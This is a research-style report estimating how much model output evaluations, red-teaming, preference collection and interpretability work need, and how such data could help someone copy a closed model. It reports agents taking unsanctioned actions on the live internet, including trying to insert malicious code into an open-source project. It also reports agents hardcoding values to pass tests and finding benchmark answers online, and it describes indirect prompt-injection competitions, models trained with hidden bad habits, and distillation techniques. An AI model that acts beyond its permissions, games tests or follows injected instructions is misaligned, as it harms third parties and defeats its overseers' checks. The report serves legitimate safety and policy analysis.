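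Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, counts output tokens alone and divides the total a model uses on the company's Intelligence Index by the number of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000, though both got the same score. At those rates, a thousand tasks would take 27 million output tokens with GPT-6 Astra and 78 million with Claude Fable 5.1. A limit set at the lower figure would stop an evaluation of Claude Fable 5.1 about a third of the way through.

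| Evaluation | Attempts per model | Tokens per model | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | about 2,400 | 280 million | Unclear, probably some input |
| *Risky-Bench* | about 1,000 | 50 million | Output, estimated |
| McFadyen and colleagues | 3,980 | up to 54.8 billion | Input, output and reasoning |
| AISI's cyber challenges | 355 | up to 17.75 billion | Input, output and reasoning |
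| Artificial Analysis, per 1,000 tasks | 1,000 | 27–78 million | Output |

### How fast the volume is growing

For models up to Claude Opus 4, AISI averaged results over ten runs of up to 2.5 million tokens each on its easier cyber challenges. It now averages results over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each on the harder ones. The maximum per challenge has therefore risen from 25 million tokens to 250 million.

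The main reason is that agents can now do longer tasks, and longer tasks take more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete it. The comparison covers 78 of AISI's cyber challenges and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Agents need thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These counts include input tokens, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

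Token use on a task rises with the time a person would need for it, to the power of about 0.7 to 1.0. AISI had earlier estimated that the length of cyber task frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, or grows nearly sixfold a year. Testing a model at the edge of its ability would then take about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year as the year before. This estimate is based on cyber and software tasks, and more efficient models would slow the growth. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used a third as many tokens per task as its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's coding index. Output tokens should also grow more slowly than total tokens, because models re-read more in longer runs. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgments about scientific ideas, raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally.

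Cutting evaluation runs short saves tokens but makes a model look less capable than it is. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably complete challenges that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could complete challenges that take around four hours. A tight cap on output volume would have the same effect as cutting runs short, and it would first cut off the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

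Evaluators can save some tokens. All the models on HealthBench stopped improving within the usual budget, so longer runs there would have wasted tokens. An evaluator also doesn't need separate runs for separate budgets, since one long run shows whether the agent had succeeded by 1 million, 10 million or 50 million tokens. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the early steps of a run whether the agent will succeed, so that the evaluator can stop the run early. On three agent benchmarks, this greatly reduced token use and largely preserved the models' scores and rankings. This method seems better suited to leaderboards than to tests for dangerous abilities, where a rare late success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

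### What the transcripts are worth to a copier

The best evaluation transcripts are close to ideal training data because someone has already collected hard tasks, a strong model has worked through them, and a program has checked the results. McFadyen and colleagues scored TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro with software tests, and FrontierMath by running the model's code and comparing its answers with reference solutions. Someone copying the model could keep the attempts that passed and train on them with no further grading.

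For example, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* ran eight models four times each on 500 bug-fixing problems, and all 16,000 transcripts are available to download. All eight models solved 230 problems and all eight failed another 100, so the set contains each model's solutions to between 230 and 400 problems, including every step the agent took to reach them.

Failed attempts are less useful for distillation, and they tend to be longer. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens per problem on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved. Much of the extra work in runs that used many tokens went into viewing and editing the same files again. A hard evaluation can therefore produce a huge amount of output with few good examples. The best agent on HAL's SciCode benchmark, which asks for scientific programs, solved only 9% of the problems. Failed attempts still have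 some use, since barely half of the solutions in the s1 training set were correct.

A passing score doesn't guarantee a good training example either. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass tests on two benchmarks. A student model trained on those transcripts might learn to cheat.

Multiple-choice answers are the least useful outputs for distillation if the model gives only the letter. A thousand letters contain almost no information about how the model chose them, and training on bare answers barely improved the law student model in *BRIDGE*. If the model explains its reasoning before answering, the transcript contains a worked solution.

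Repeated attempts at a task also add more to the output volume than to a copier's dataset. McFadyen and colleagues collected 3,980 attempts per model on only 398 distinct tasks. In terms of the two budgets described earlier, an evaluation has a large query budget and a small data budget. A student model probably learns much less from a fifth correct solution to the same bug than from a first solution to a new one. An evaluator who runs 100 tasks 50 times each is therefore a smaller copying risk than one who runs 5,000 tasks once, even though both generate the same amount of text.

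This is only partly reassuring, because copying a narrow skill can take very few examples. A few hundred verified solutions to hard tasks might be enough to help a student model that is already good at programming. Several benchmarks together would provide thousands.

### What the evaluator has to keep

An evaluator needs very little text to report a pass rate. One row per attempt is enough, listing the task, model version, settings, score and number of tokens used. McFadyen and colleagues made 3,980 attempts with each model. At 100 tokens per row, a table of one model's attempts would take about 400,000 tokens, none of them written by the model. Readers could recalculate every pass rate and margin of error from that table. If it also recorded when each success came, they could redraw the curves of performance against budget.

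The table can't show whether the scores are valid. HAL's team analysed its logs and found a serious error. Some of the example conversations supplied with a scaffold for the customer-service benchmark came from the test itself. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold and had to discard the results. The logs also showed that some agents had found the benchmark's answers online and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

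To find such problems, HAL's team had a language model search 2,184 transcripts, then checked some of its findings by hand. They checked 31 to 49 transcripts for each of three questions, and the language model was right in 87% to 100% of them. A few dozen transcripts were therefore enough to show that the flagged problems were mostly real, but finding out how many problems the search had missed would require going back to the full set.

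Rare behaviour is the strongest reason to keep every transcript. In 2026 AISI ran a single cyber challenge 122 times across several models. It later found that in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, the agent had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A table of passes and failures would have shown none of this, and a random sample of 20 transcripts would have had about a 15% chance of missing all 10 runs.

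## Estimating how much output red-teaming and preference data need

In AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of runs. Many faults are much rarer, and the rarer a fault is, the more text a model has to write before anyone sees it. The amount of text needed is the main difficulty in red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. Preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a record of which one is better, raises a different difficulty. Developers collect it to train models, so even an honest project produces a file that someone could use to copy the model.

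### How many attempts a rare failure takes

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A red-teamer then needs 1/*p* attempts on average to see the first failure. It can easily come later, so it's safer to plan for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The chance of seeing none in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts in a public competition described below. At that rate, finding the first failure takes 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200 attempts on average, and about 600 attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the model writes 500 tokens per attempt, 600 attempts produce 300,000 tokens.

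| Failure rate | Average attempts to first failure | Attempts for a 95% chance | Output at 500 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 12 | 34 | 17,000 tokens |
| 0.5% | 200 | 600 | 300,000 tokens |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 million tokens |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 3 million | 1.5 billion tokens |

By the same rule, a red-teamer who sees no failures in 600 attempts can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.5%. That may not be good enough for a widely used model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen thousands of times a day.

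Checking that a fix worked takes more output than finding the failure. If a developer thinks it has halved a failure rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, a tester needs about 9,400 attempts on each version of the model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 500 tokens per attempt, testing both versions takes 9.4 million tokens of output.

Jones and colleagues describe a way to estimate rare risks with less output. A prompt that doesn't produce bad behaviour on one try might still produce it one time in a thousand. They call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for a modest set of prompts, then use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

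However, measuring a small probability by sampling takes many answers per prompt, which uses up much of the saving. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by using the model's token probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without generating it. An enclave that shows token probabilities could therefore reduce the output red-teamers need, but it would also let a copier learn more from each token. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, so it can't forecast the effects of a new kind of attack.

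### Two public competitions

The best figures for large-scale human red-teaming come from two competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, which lasted from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, across 22 models and 44 simulated situations, and over 60,000 succeeded. That is an average of about 82,000 attempts per model (1.8 million ÷ 22), with about one success in every 30 attempts.

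The second competition was smaller and covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models after removing duplicates, or about 21,000 per model. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

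Even these numbers put only a loose upper limit on how often the more robust models fail. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. Nobody succeeded in 24 of the scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate in each of those 24 could still be as high as 0.9%.

Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off. A cap that halved the attempts would probably have halved the successes. Red-teamers also need more attempts as models improve. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. If a new model fails a tenth as often as an old one, red-teamers need ten times as many attempts to find the same number of failures.

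Neither competition published the length of the models' replies. In the second, each attempt was a single turn, in which the agent could call several tools before giving a final answer. For that format, 200 to 1,000 output tokens per attempt seems reasonable, which gives 4 to 21 million tokens per model. The same range gives 16 to 82 million per model for the first competition. The second competition's organisers switched off written-out reasoning for most models. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, its total would have been over 100 million tokens per model.

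Red-teamers can save output by reusing attacks that have already worked. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of them and found that most agents broke their rules in nearly every situation within 10 to 100 queries. Testing all 44 situations this way would take at most 4,400 queries per model, about a twentieth of what the competition used. But saved attacks only test for known weaknesses. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to each new defence.

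### Automated audits

Researchers increasingly use one model to audit another. The auditor writes the user's side of a conversation, the target replies, and a third model may judge the result. These audits use fewer attempts than the competitions, but each attempt is longer.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026) used 100 recorded sessions between people and coding agents as starting points. Each of three target models went through those sessions under three different audit instructions, for a total of 900 audits, or 300 per model. Anthropic's audits are larger. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the company's method, reports 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios.

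If the target writes 20 replies of 500 tokens in each session, the volumes compare with the competitions as follows:

| Project | Attempts or sessions per model | Assumed output each | Output per model, input excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition | 82,000 | 200–1,000 tokens | 16–82 million tokens |
| 2026 competition | 21,000 | 200–1,000 tokens | 4–21 million tokens |
| Anthropic's behavioural audit | 2,300 | 10,000 tokens | 23 million tokens |
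| Overeagerness audits | 300 | 10,000 tokens | 3 million tokens |

These figures leave out what the investigator writes, which can be substantial. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 models hidden bad habits and had an investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, try to discover them. The investigator wrote 25,000 tokens per run, not counting the targets' replies. With 16 runs for each model under each of 13 sets of tools, that came to about 290 million tokens. An outside team that used an enclave's model as both investigator and target would need an allowance that covered the output of both.

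### What red-teaming transcripts are worth to a copier

About 97% of the attempts in the second competition failed. In a failed attempt, the agent typically carries on with an ordinary task, such as summarising emails, or declines to do what the attacker wants. A student model would learn little from either, because it can probably summarise emails already and a large file of refusals would mostly teach it to refuse. Anthropic says copiers go after agentic reasoning, tool use and coding abilities.

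The number of distinct prompts overstates how much a copier could learn from this data. Dziemian and colleagues removed repeated attacks, so the text of nearly every attempt was different, and the data budget was about as large as the query budget. But the agents were doing the same 41 tasks throughout. A copier would learn more from a few thousand different programming problems than from 271,588 variations on those tasks.

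Audits can produce material that is more useful to copiers. The overeagerness audits have agents continue real coding sessions, so their transcripts contain the kind of work copiers want, though 300 transcripts is a small number. The investigator's text may be more valuable than the target's, because it shows a capable model planning, testing ideas and changing its approach over a long task.

Successful attacks are sensitive because someone else could use them. The 44 Claude Opus 4.5 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues selected for retesting also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. If each attack contained 500 tokens, all 44 would total 22,000 tokens. People wrote them, so a meter that counts only model output would not count them.

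The organisers of both competitions dealt with this by controlling who received the attacks. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, they planned a private leaderboard for the first competition's benchmark, partly to prevent misuse. After the second, they published the testing software without the attack texts. They released only 95 attacks, all of which were on an open model and had not worked on any closed one. Each company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. Readers could still learn the success rates and the broad types of attack.

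Dangerous material can also be a tiny part of a large collection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a review of traffic from the platforms where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. Anthropic used a model to look for harmful biological content in every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk from about 133 million exchanges, and most came from Anthropic's own staff or deliberate red-teaming. An enclave could run a similar check on red-teaming exports, since a volume limit wouldn't catch a single dangerous page.

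### Collecting preference pairs

To collect a preference pair, a researcher gets two answers to the same prompt, either from one model or from two different models. A person or another model then picks the better answer. In a notice on model training, Anthropic describes a version in which its model gives several responses to a prompt and human reviewers judge them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Developers often use such judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a new answer. They then train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

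The amount of output is easy to estimate:

**volume = prompts × answers per prompt × tokens per answer**

The formula doesn't include the number of human judgments, because any number of people can rate the same answers. Answer length matters a lot, and it has grown as models have moved from conversation to longer tasks.

An older example is HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that Anthropic published in 2022. *UrbanAlign* (2026) lists it at 170,000 pairs of answers. At 200 tokens per answer, which suits a short chat, the 340,000 answers would contain about 68 million tokens.

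*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) has far fewer pairs but probably more text. Real users asked two unnamed models to build a website, tried both results and voted for the one they preferred. The dataset contains 6,858 comparisons, each with the user's prompt, the two finished websites and the full record of how each agent built its site. If the models wrote 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in each of the 13,716 agent runs, the dataset contains 137 to 343 million tokens of output. The models must have generated more than the dataset contains, because the researchers dropped ties, sites that didn't work, and votes from users who had looked at the sites for less than a minute.

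At the other extreme, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) collected 12,000 judgments on only 400 outputs. The researchers took 100 descriptions of phone screens and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produce four versions of each. Four versions make six pairs, so there were 600 pairs in total, and 20 people judged all of them. At an assumed 3,000 tokens of code per screen, the study needed 1.2 million tokens. If each judgment had used a new pair of screens, the study would have needed 24,000 screens and 72 million tokens.

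| Dataset | Judgments | Model answers | Assumed tokens per answer | Output, input excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 170,000 | 340,000 | 200 | 68 million tokens |
| *Interaction-as-a-Judge* | 6,858 | 13,716 | 10,000–25,000 | 137–343 million tokens |
| *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* | 12,000 | 400 | 3,000 | 1.2 million tokens |

A developer's own work can produce far more output. The 133 million exchanges that The Next Web reports came from roughly 50,000 people over eleven months, or about 2,700 exchanges per person. At 500 tokens each, they contain about 66 billion tokens, more than three times the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set. Some of this was red-teaming, and most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations as well as rate fixed answers. The largest copying campaign that Anthropic has reported involved 151 million exchanges, so the count alone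 would hardly distinguish the company's contractors from Alibaba.

### When the product is training data

Evaluators can report a score and red-teamers can report a failure rate, but people who collect preference data usually want to publish or use the actual pairs. So of the kinds of research considered so far, collecting preference data is the hardest to tell from copying.

A copier can use the pairs without training a reward model, by throwing away the losing answers and doing supervised fine-tuning on the winning ones. Doing that with *Interaction-as-a-Judge* would give 6,858 worked examples of building a website, each of which a person preferred to an alternative. That is nearly seven times as many as the s1 student trained on. The comparison is loose because web development is a different skill, but 6,858 examples are clearly enough to be useful to a copier.

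Safety research can also produce training data in other ways. To create some of their test models, Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Claude Sonnet act out each bad habit in conversation. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on 6,000 transcripts per habit, half of them ordinary conversations. This is technically distillation, but its purpose was to instill the bad habits, and other researchers need the resulting models to test their auditing methods. If an outside team applied to do the same with a closed model, its request would look much like one from someone trying to copy the model.

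Rating work can also let people use the model for other purposes. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used its models outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought distillation was by far the most worrying thing the contractors could have used it for. Nobody has reported that they distilled it.

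### Grades as a reward signal

A student model can copy a teacher without seeing any of its full answers, because reinforcement learning needs only scores for the student's own answers. A program can often score maths and code, but there is usually no such program for an essay or a research plan, so a strong model's judgment is very useful for those.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude in this way, prompting it to grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria, so that it worked as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic found three uses, including grading, within DeepSeek's first 150,000 or so exchanges, but didn't publish what share was grading. Anthropic later reported that Zhipu used Claude to judge outputs and to score and filter its training data. In a campaign to copy cybersecurity skills, Zhipu took solutions from another American company's model and used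 Claude mainly to grade them.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a related method that works even if the copier can see only the teacher's text. The teacher supplies several answers to each prompt, and the student writes its own. Training then adjusts the student using feedback based on the teacher's text. Like a fixed set of examples, this method shows the student how the teacher would answer, but it also evaluates what the student currently writes, including mistakes the teacher would never make.

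Grading needs very little output. Suppose a copier has 10,000 prompts and its student writes eight answers to each, so the teacher has to grade 80,000 answers. If the teacher returns only a score of about five tokens for each, it writes 400,000 tokens in total, less than a tenth of the s1 training set. The answers it reads might contain 400 million tokens, but a limit on output would not count them.

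A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so a copier learns much less from one grade than from one worked solution. But reinforcement learning still works when the grader is a program that checks code, which often returns only a single bit, pass or fail. If the grader explains each grade in 500 tokens, the 80,000 grades become 40 million tokens of output.

A limit on calls would catch more of this grading than a limit on tokens, since grading 80,000 answers separately takes 80,000 calls. The copier could reduce that to 10,000 calls by sending all eight answers to a prompt together. An enclave would make the grading harder to use, because a student model outside it changes as it trains, so the copier would have to keep bringing in new answers and taking out new grades. But the copier could instead collect grades once and train its own reward model on them, after which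 it would no longer need the teacher.

Grading is also routine in honest research, so an enclave can't forbid it outright. Dziemian and colleagues used a model to score agents' final replies in most of their scenarios, and Sheshadri and colleagues used one to decide whether the investigator had found the hidden habit. It matters whose answers the model grades. A red-teamer usually wants grades for the model under study. Someone who brings in thousands of answers from an outside model and asks for scores may be comparing models, but a copier would do exactly the same thing.

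### Ratings without the answers

Some preference research carries almost none of this risk. The phone-screen study needed only 400 outputs for its 12,000 judgments. A similar study in an enclave could export one row per judgment, with a code for the person, a code for the pair, the choice and how strongly the person felt. At 20 tokens per row, the file would contain 240,000 tokens, and the model would have written none of them.

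A researcher could use that file to measure how often people agree, whether some people have consistently different tastes, or which of two models people prefer. It would be of very little use to someone trying to copy the model, because knowing that person 7 strongly preferred screen B to screen A doesn't help them produce screen B.

Publishing ratings without the text they refer to makes the data harder for others to reuse. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* tests whether a model can predict which website a user will choose, and nobody could repeat that test without the prompts and the websites. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting judgments on answers from an open model, which they can publish freely. That works for studying how people judge answers in general, but not for questions about the closed model itself, such as whether people prefer its answers when it flatters them. For those,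 researchers need the closed model's text during the study, even if they could publish the ratings alone.

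## Estimating what interpretability work needs

Interpretability researchers study how a model computes its answers, often without needing it to write anything. They run existing text through the model and record what happens inside. A project can therefore process billions of tokens without adding to a count of output tokens.

### What researchers record

As a model reads a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand activations and passes it to the next layer. The model turns the final layer's activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) observe in *NNsight and NDIF* that research on a model's internals follows a common pattern, in which researchers insert their own code between the model's steps. That code might record or change activations, edit the weights, or compute gradients, which show how sensitive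 a result is to each internal number.

Researchers change a model's activations to find out what those activations do. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their code supplies the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three activations in layer 16 to 10, which changes the model's next word from "truth" to "lie". The experiment needs a four-word prompt and one prediction.

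A full study repeats such tests many times. Suppose a team has 100 pairs of prompts, each 20 tokens long, and wants to find where in the model the difference between the prompts in each pair starts to affect the answer. It copies activations from one prompt's run into the other's, one position and one layer at a time, and records how the probability of the right answer changes. In a model with 80 layers, this takes 100 × 20 × 80 = 160,000 runs. The model reads 3.2 million tokens and writes none, and the 160,000 resulting numbers fit in less than a megabyte. A cap on written tokens would not affect this study, but a cap on calls might block it, since 160,000 is slightly more than the number of exchanges Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek.

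### Sixteen kilobytes per token

Activations take up far more space than text. If a layer produces 8,192 numbers per token and each number takes 2 bytes, its activations take up 16,384 bytes per token, while the token's text takes up about 4 bytes.

| Tokens processed | Text | Activations, one layer | Activations, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 megabytes | 16 gigabytes | 1.3 terabytes |
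| 1 billion | 4 gigabytes | 16 terabytes | 1.3 petabytes |

A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, so a team that wanted every layer for a billion tokens would have trouble storing the data, let alone moving it out of an enclave. Most teams study a few layers or a small sample of text. The projects that need billions of tokens are mainly those that train sparse autoencoders.

### How much text a sparse autoencoder needs

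Activations are hard to interpret directly because a single number usually helps represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits activations into more readable parts, called features. One feature might respond to mentions of French cities and another to errors in computer code.

The autoencoder's encoder converts a list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*(*x*), nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then approximates *x* by adding up the few active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding *x* accurately with few active features. Researchers can work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

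Some of these projects are very large. The autoencoder in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million features, with at most 64 active for any token. It was trained on activations from one middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o base model as the model processed 136 billion tokens of existing documents. If the layer produced 8,192 numbers per token, at two bytes each, the activations would fill 2.2 petabytes, though a team can avoid storing them by training the autoencoder while the model runs.

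*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covered far more layers, training autoencoders at three places in every layer of five Google models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It largely kept the training method of its predecessor, which used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each autoencoder and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to disk. Academic projects can be much smaller. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) used 500 million tokens and one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which produces 4,096 numbers per token. Those activations would fill about 4 terabytes.

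Teams may be able to manage with less data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how many distinct activations the autoencoder saw, repeating them more often when there were fewer. As the number of distinct activations grew, quality rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a training budget of 1.28 billion tokens. The middle column gives the smallest tested set that came within half a percentage point of the best reconstruction score.

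| Features in the autoencoder | Different tokens needed | Storage at 2 bytes per number |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 0.16 terabytes |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 0.33 terabytes |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 0.66 terabytes |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 1.3 terabytes |

Storing fresh activations for the whole budget would have taken 10.5 terabytes, so reuse cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. The requirement doubles each time the number of features doubles. If this held up to 2.1 million features, an autoencoder the size of the GPT-4o one would need about 3 billion different tokens instead of 136 billion. This extrapolation goes far beyond what Koriagin and colleagues tested, since their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

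Reuse also limits safety research, because researchers can't find a feature by going through the same activations again if it never appeared in them. By the same formula as for rare failures in red-teaming, a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 20% chance of being absent from a set of 160 million. The formula is only a rough guide because neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but a researcher looking for signs of a rare behaviour has good reason to ask for more text than the table lists.

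Almost all of this is input. The main exception is research on how a model behaves in conversation. McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public collections, had the Gemma models answer them, and trained their existing autoencoders further on the resulting activations. If a team in an enclave did the same with a million prompts and 500-token replies, the model would write 500 million tokens. Paired with their prompts, these replies would be as useful to someone copying the model as any other prompt-answer pairs, but the team would have little need to export them once it had recorded the activations.

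### What token probabilities add

Written text shows only the token the teacher produced at each step. After "The capital of Australia is", a student trained on the text would see only "Canberra". The full probabilities might show Canberra at 90%, Sydney at 6% and Melbourne at 1%, along with a value for every other token in the vocabulary. A student trained on these values also learns how much probability the teacher gave the alternatives.

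Storing all of them is impractical. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) puts the storage needed for Llama 3 at 128 petabytes per trillion tokens, or 128 kilobytes per token. That is eight times the size of the activations of the layer in the example above.

They found that a tiny sample works about as well. At each position in a text, they drew 50 tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities. Many draws gave the same token, so each position had about 12 different tokens on average. Each token and its count took 3 bytes to store, or about 36 bytes per position. A trillion tokens would need about 36 terabytes.

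To test the method, they trained students with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The scores are averages over tests of language understanding:

| What the student learned from | Score | Score after training to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Text and the 12 highest probabilities | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| Text and 12 sampled probabilities | 57.5 | 59.4 |
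| Text and all probabilities | 57.5 | 58.4 |

The teacher read 100 billion tokens of existing text and supplied probabilities for each position, so a cap on written tokens would not have counted any of this use. With a text-only interface, a copier could get the same sample by asking the teacher to continue the text by one token, 50 times at every position. For 100 billion positions, that would take 5 trillion calls and 5 trillion output tokens.

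The experiment doesn't show how far probabilities would lower the copying threshold for a particular skill. Anshumann and colleagues trained small models from scratch, while a copier would more likely fine-tune a capable student on a few million tokens. The benefit also depended on how well the teacher matched the text. In another test, a student with 300 million parameters scored 40.1 from text alone and 40.2 with the teacher's probabilities. The score rose to 41.1 only after the researchers trained the teacher further on the same kind of text. An outsider couldn't normally retrain a closed model, but could probably avoid the problem by using text the teacher generated.

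Providers have another reason to restrict access to probabilities. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could use it to work out part of a closed model's weights, and some providers then limited what their interfaces returned.

### Why activations could be worth still more

Activations show the steps that lead to the teacher's output probabilities, so a copier can train a student to reproduce some of those steps as well as the final prediction. Activations from the final layer are especially informative because the model calculates all its token probabilities from them.

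Anshumann and colleagues think that matching activations might improve distillation further, but they didn't try it because of the storage it would need. Storing the activations from one layer of the teacher for their 100 billion tokens would have taken about 820 terabytes, compared with 3.6 terabytes for the sampled probabilities. If the student has fewer or smaller layers than the teacher, the copier also has to decide which parts should correspond and train a way to translate between them.

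Storage is much less of an obstacle to copying a narrow skill. The s1 student learned contest maths from an estimated 5 to 10 million tokens. One layer's activations for 10 million tokens would take 164 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The interface profile can therefore matter more than the number of tokens.

### What researchers want to take out

Researchers usually want to export something much smaller than the data they worked with. The sizes below are for a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer. The ratings in the last column are judgments based on what each item contains.

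| Export | Size | Use to a copier |
|---|---|---|
| Figures and scores | Under 1 megabyte | Almost none |
| One probe | 33 kilobytes | Very low |
| Descriptions of 262,144 features | 52 megabytes | Low |
| One autoencoder with 262,144 features | 8.6 gigabytes | Low |
| Transcoders for all 80 layers | 690 gigabytes | Possibly high |
| Sampled probabilities for 10 million tokens | 360 megabytes | High |
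| One layer's activations for 10 million tokens | 164 gigabytes | High |

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether the model is reading a false statement. It needs only one weight for each of the layer's 8,192 numbers. A copier could do little with it, because a probe works only on activations from the model and layer it was trained on.

Feature descriptions show that a token count can be misleading. McDougall and colleagues had a model write them by showing it texts that activate a feature and texts that don't, then asking for an explanation. They checked each explanation by having the model use it to pick out the activating texts from a shuffled list. At 50 tokens per description, 262,144 features would take about 13 million tokens, more than the whole s1 training set. But a long list of labels such as "mentions of French cities"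 would be a poor way to teach a student model to reason. Researchers could also have an open model write the descriptions, so that the closed model wouldn't write any.

The table uses 262,144 features because *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends autoencoders of that width for most people. Such an autoencoder has 2 × 262,144 × 8,192 ≈ 4.3 billion parameters. It can split up and rebuild activations but can't produce them, so it is of limited use to someone without the model. But a student model with 4.3 billion parameters would fill a file of the same size. If researchers can train networks inside the enclave, a size limit that lets an autoencoder out would also let out a small copy of the model.

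Transcoders resemble autoencoders but carry more risk. A transcoder learns to imitate one of the model's processing steps by predicting the step's output from its input. A set covering every layer would approximate much of the model's computation, but not the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Google could safely publish transcoders for its Gemma models because anyone can already download the weights. Publishing a full set for a closed model would be more like releasing a partial copy of the model than reporting a research finding.

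Raw activations help a copier much more in large quantities. A researcher training a probe might need one layer's activations for the last token of each of 1,000 prompts, which take up 16 megabytes and would hardly help a copier. The same layer's activations for every token of thousands of worked solutions would help much more.

### Sending code to the model

Researchers don't have to move activations out if they can send their analysis to where the model runs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, already lets them do this for open models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed the service with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the models run on the centre's machines.

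A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with NNsight, NDIF's programming library. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends them to the server, which carries them out between the model's own steps. The server returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. Because NDIF keeps the models loaded and shares them among users, a job can take less than a second.

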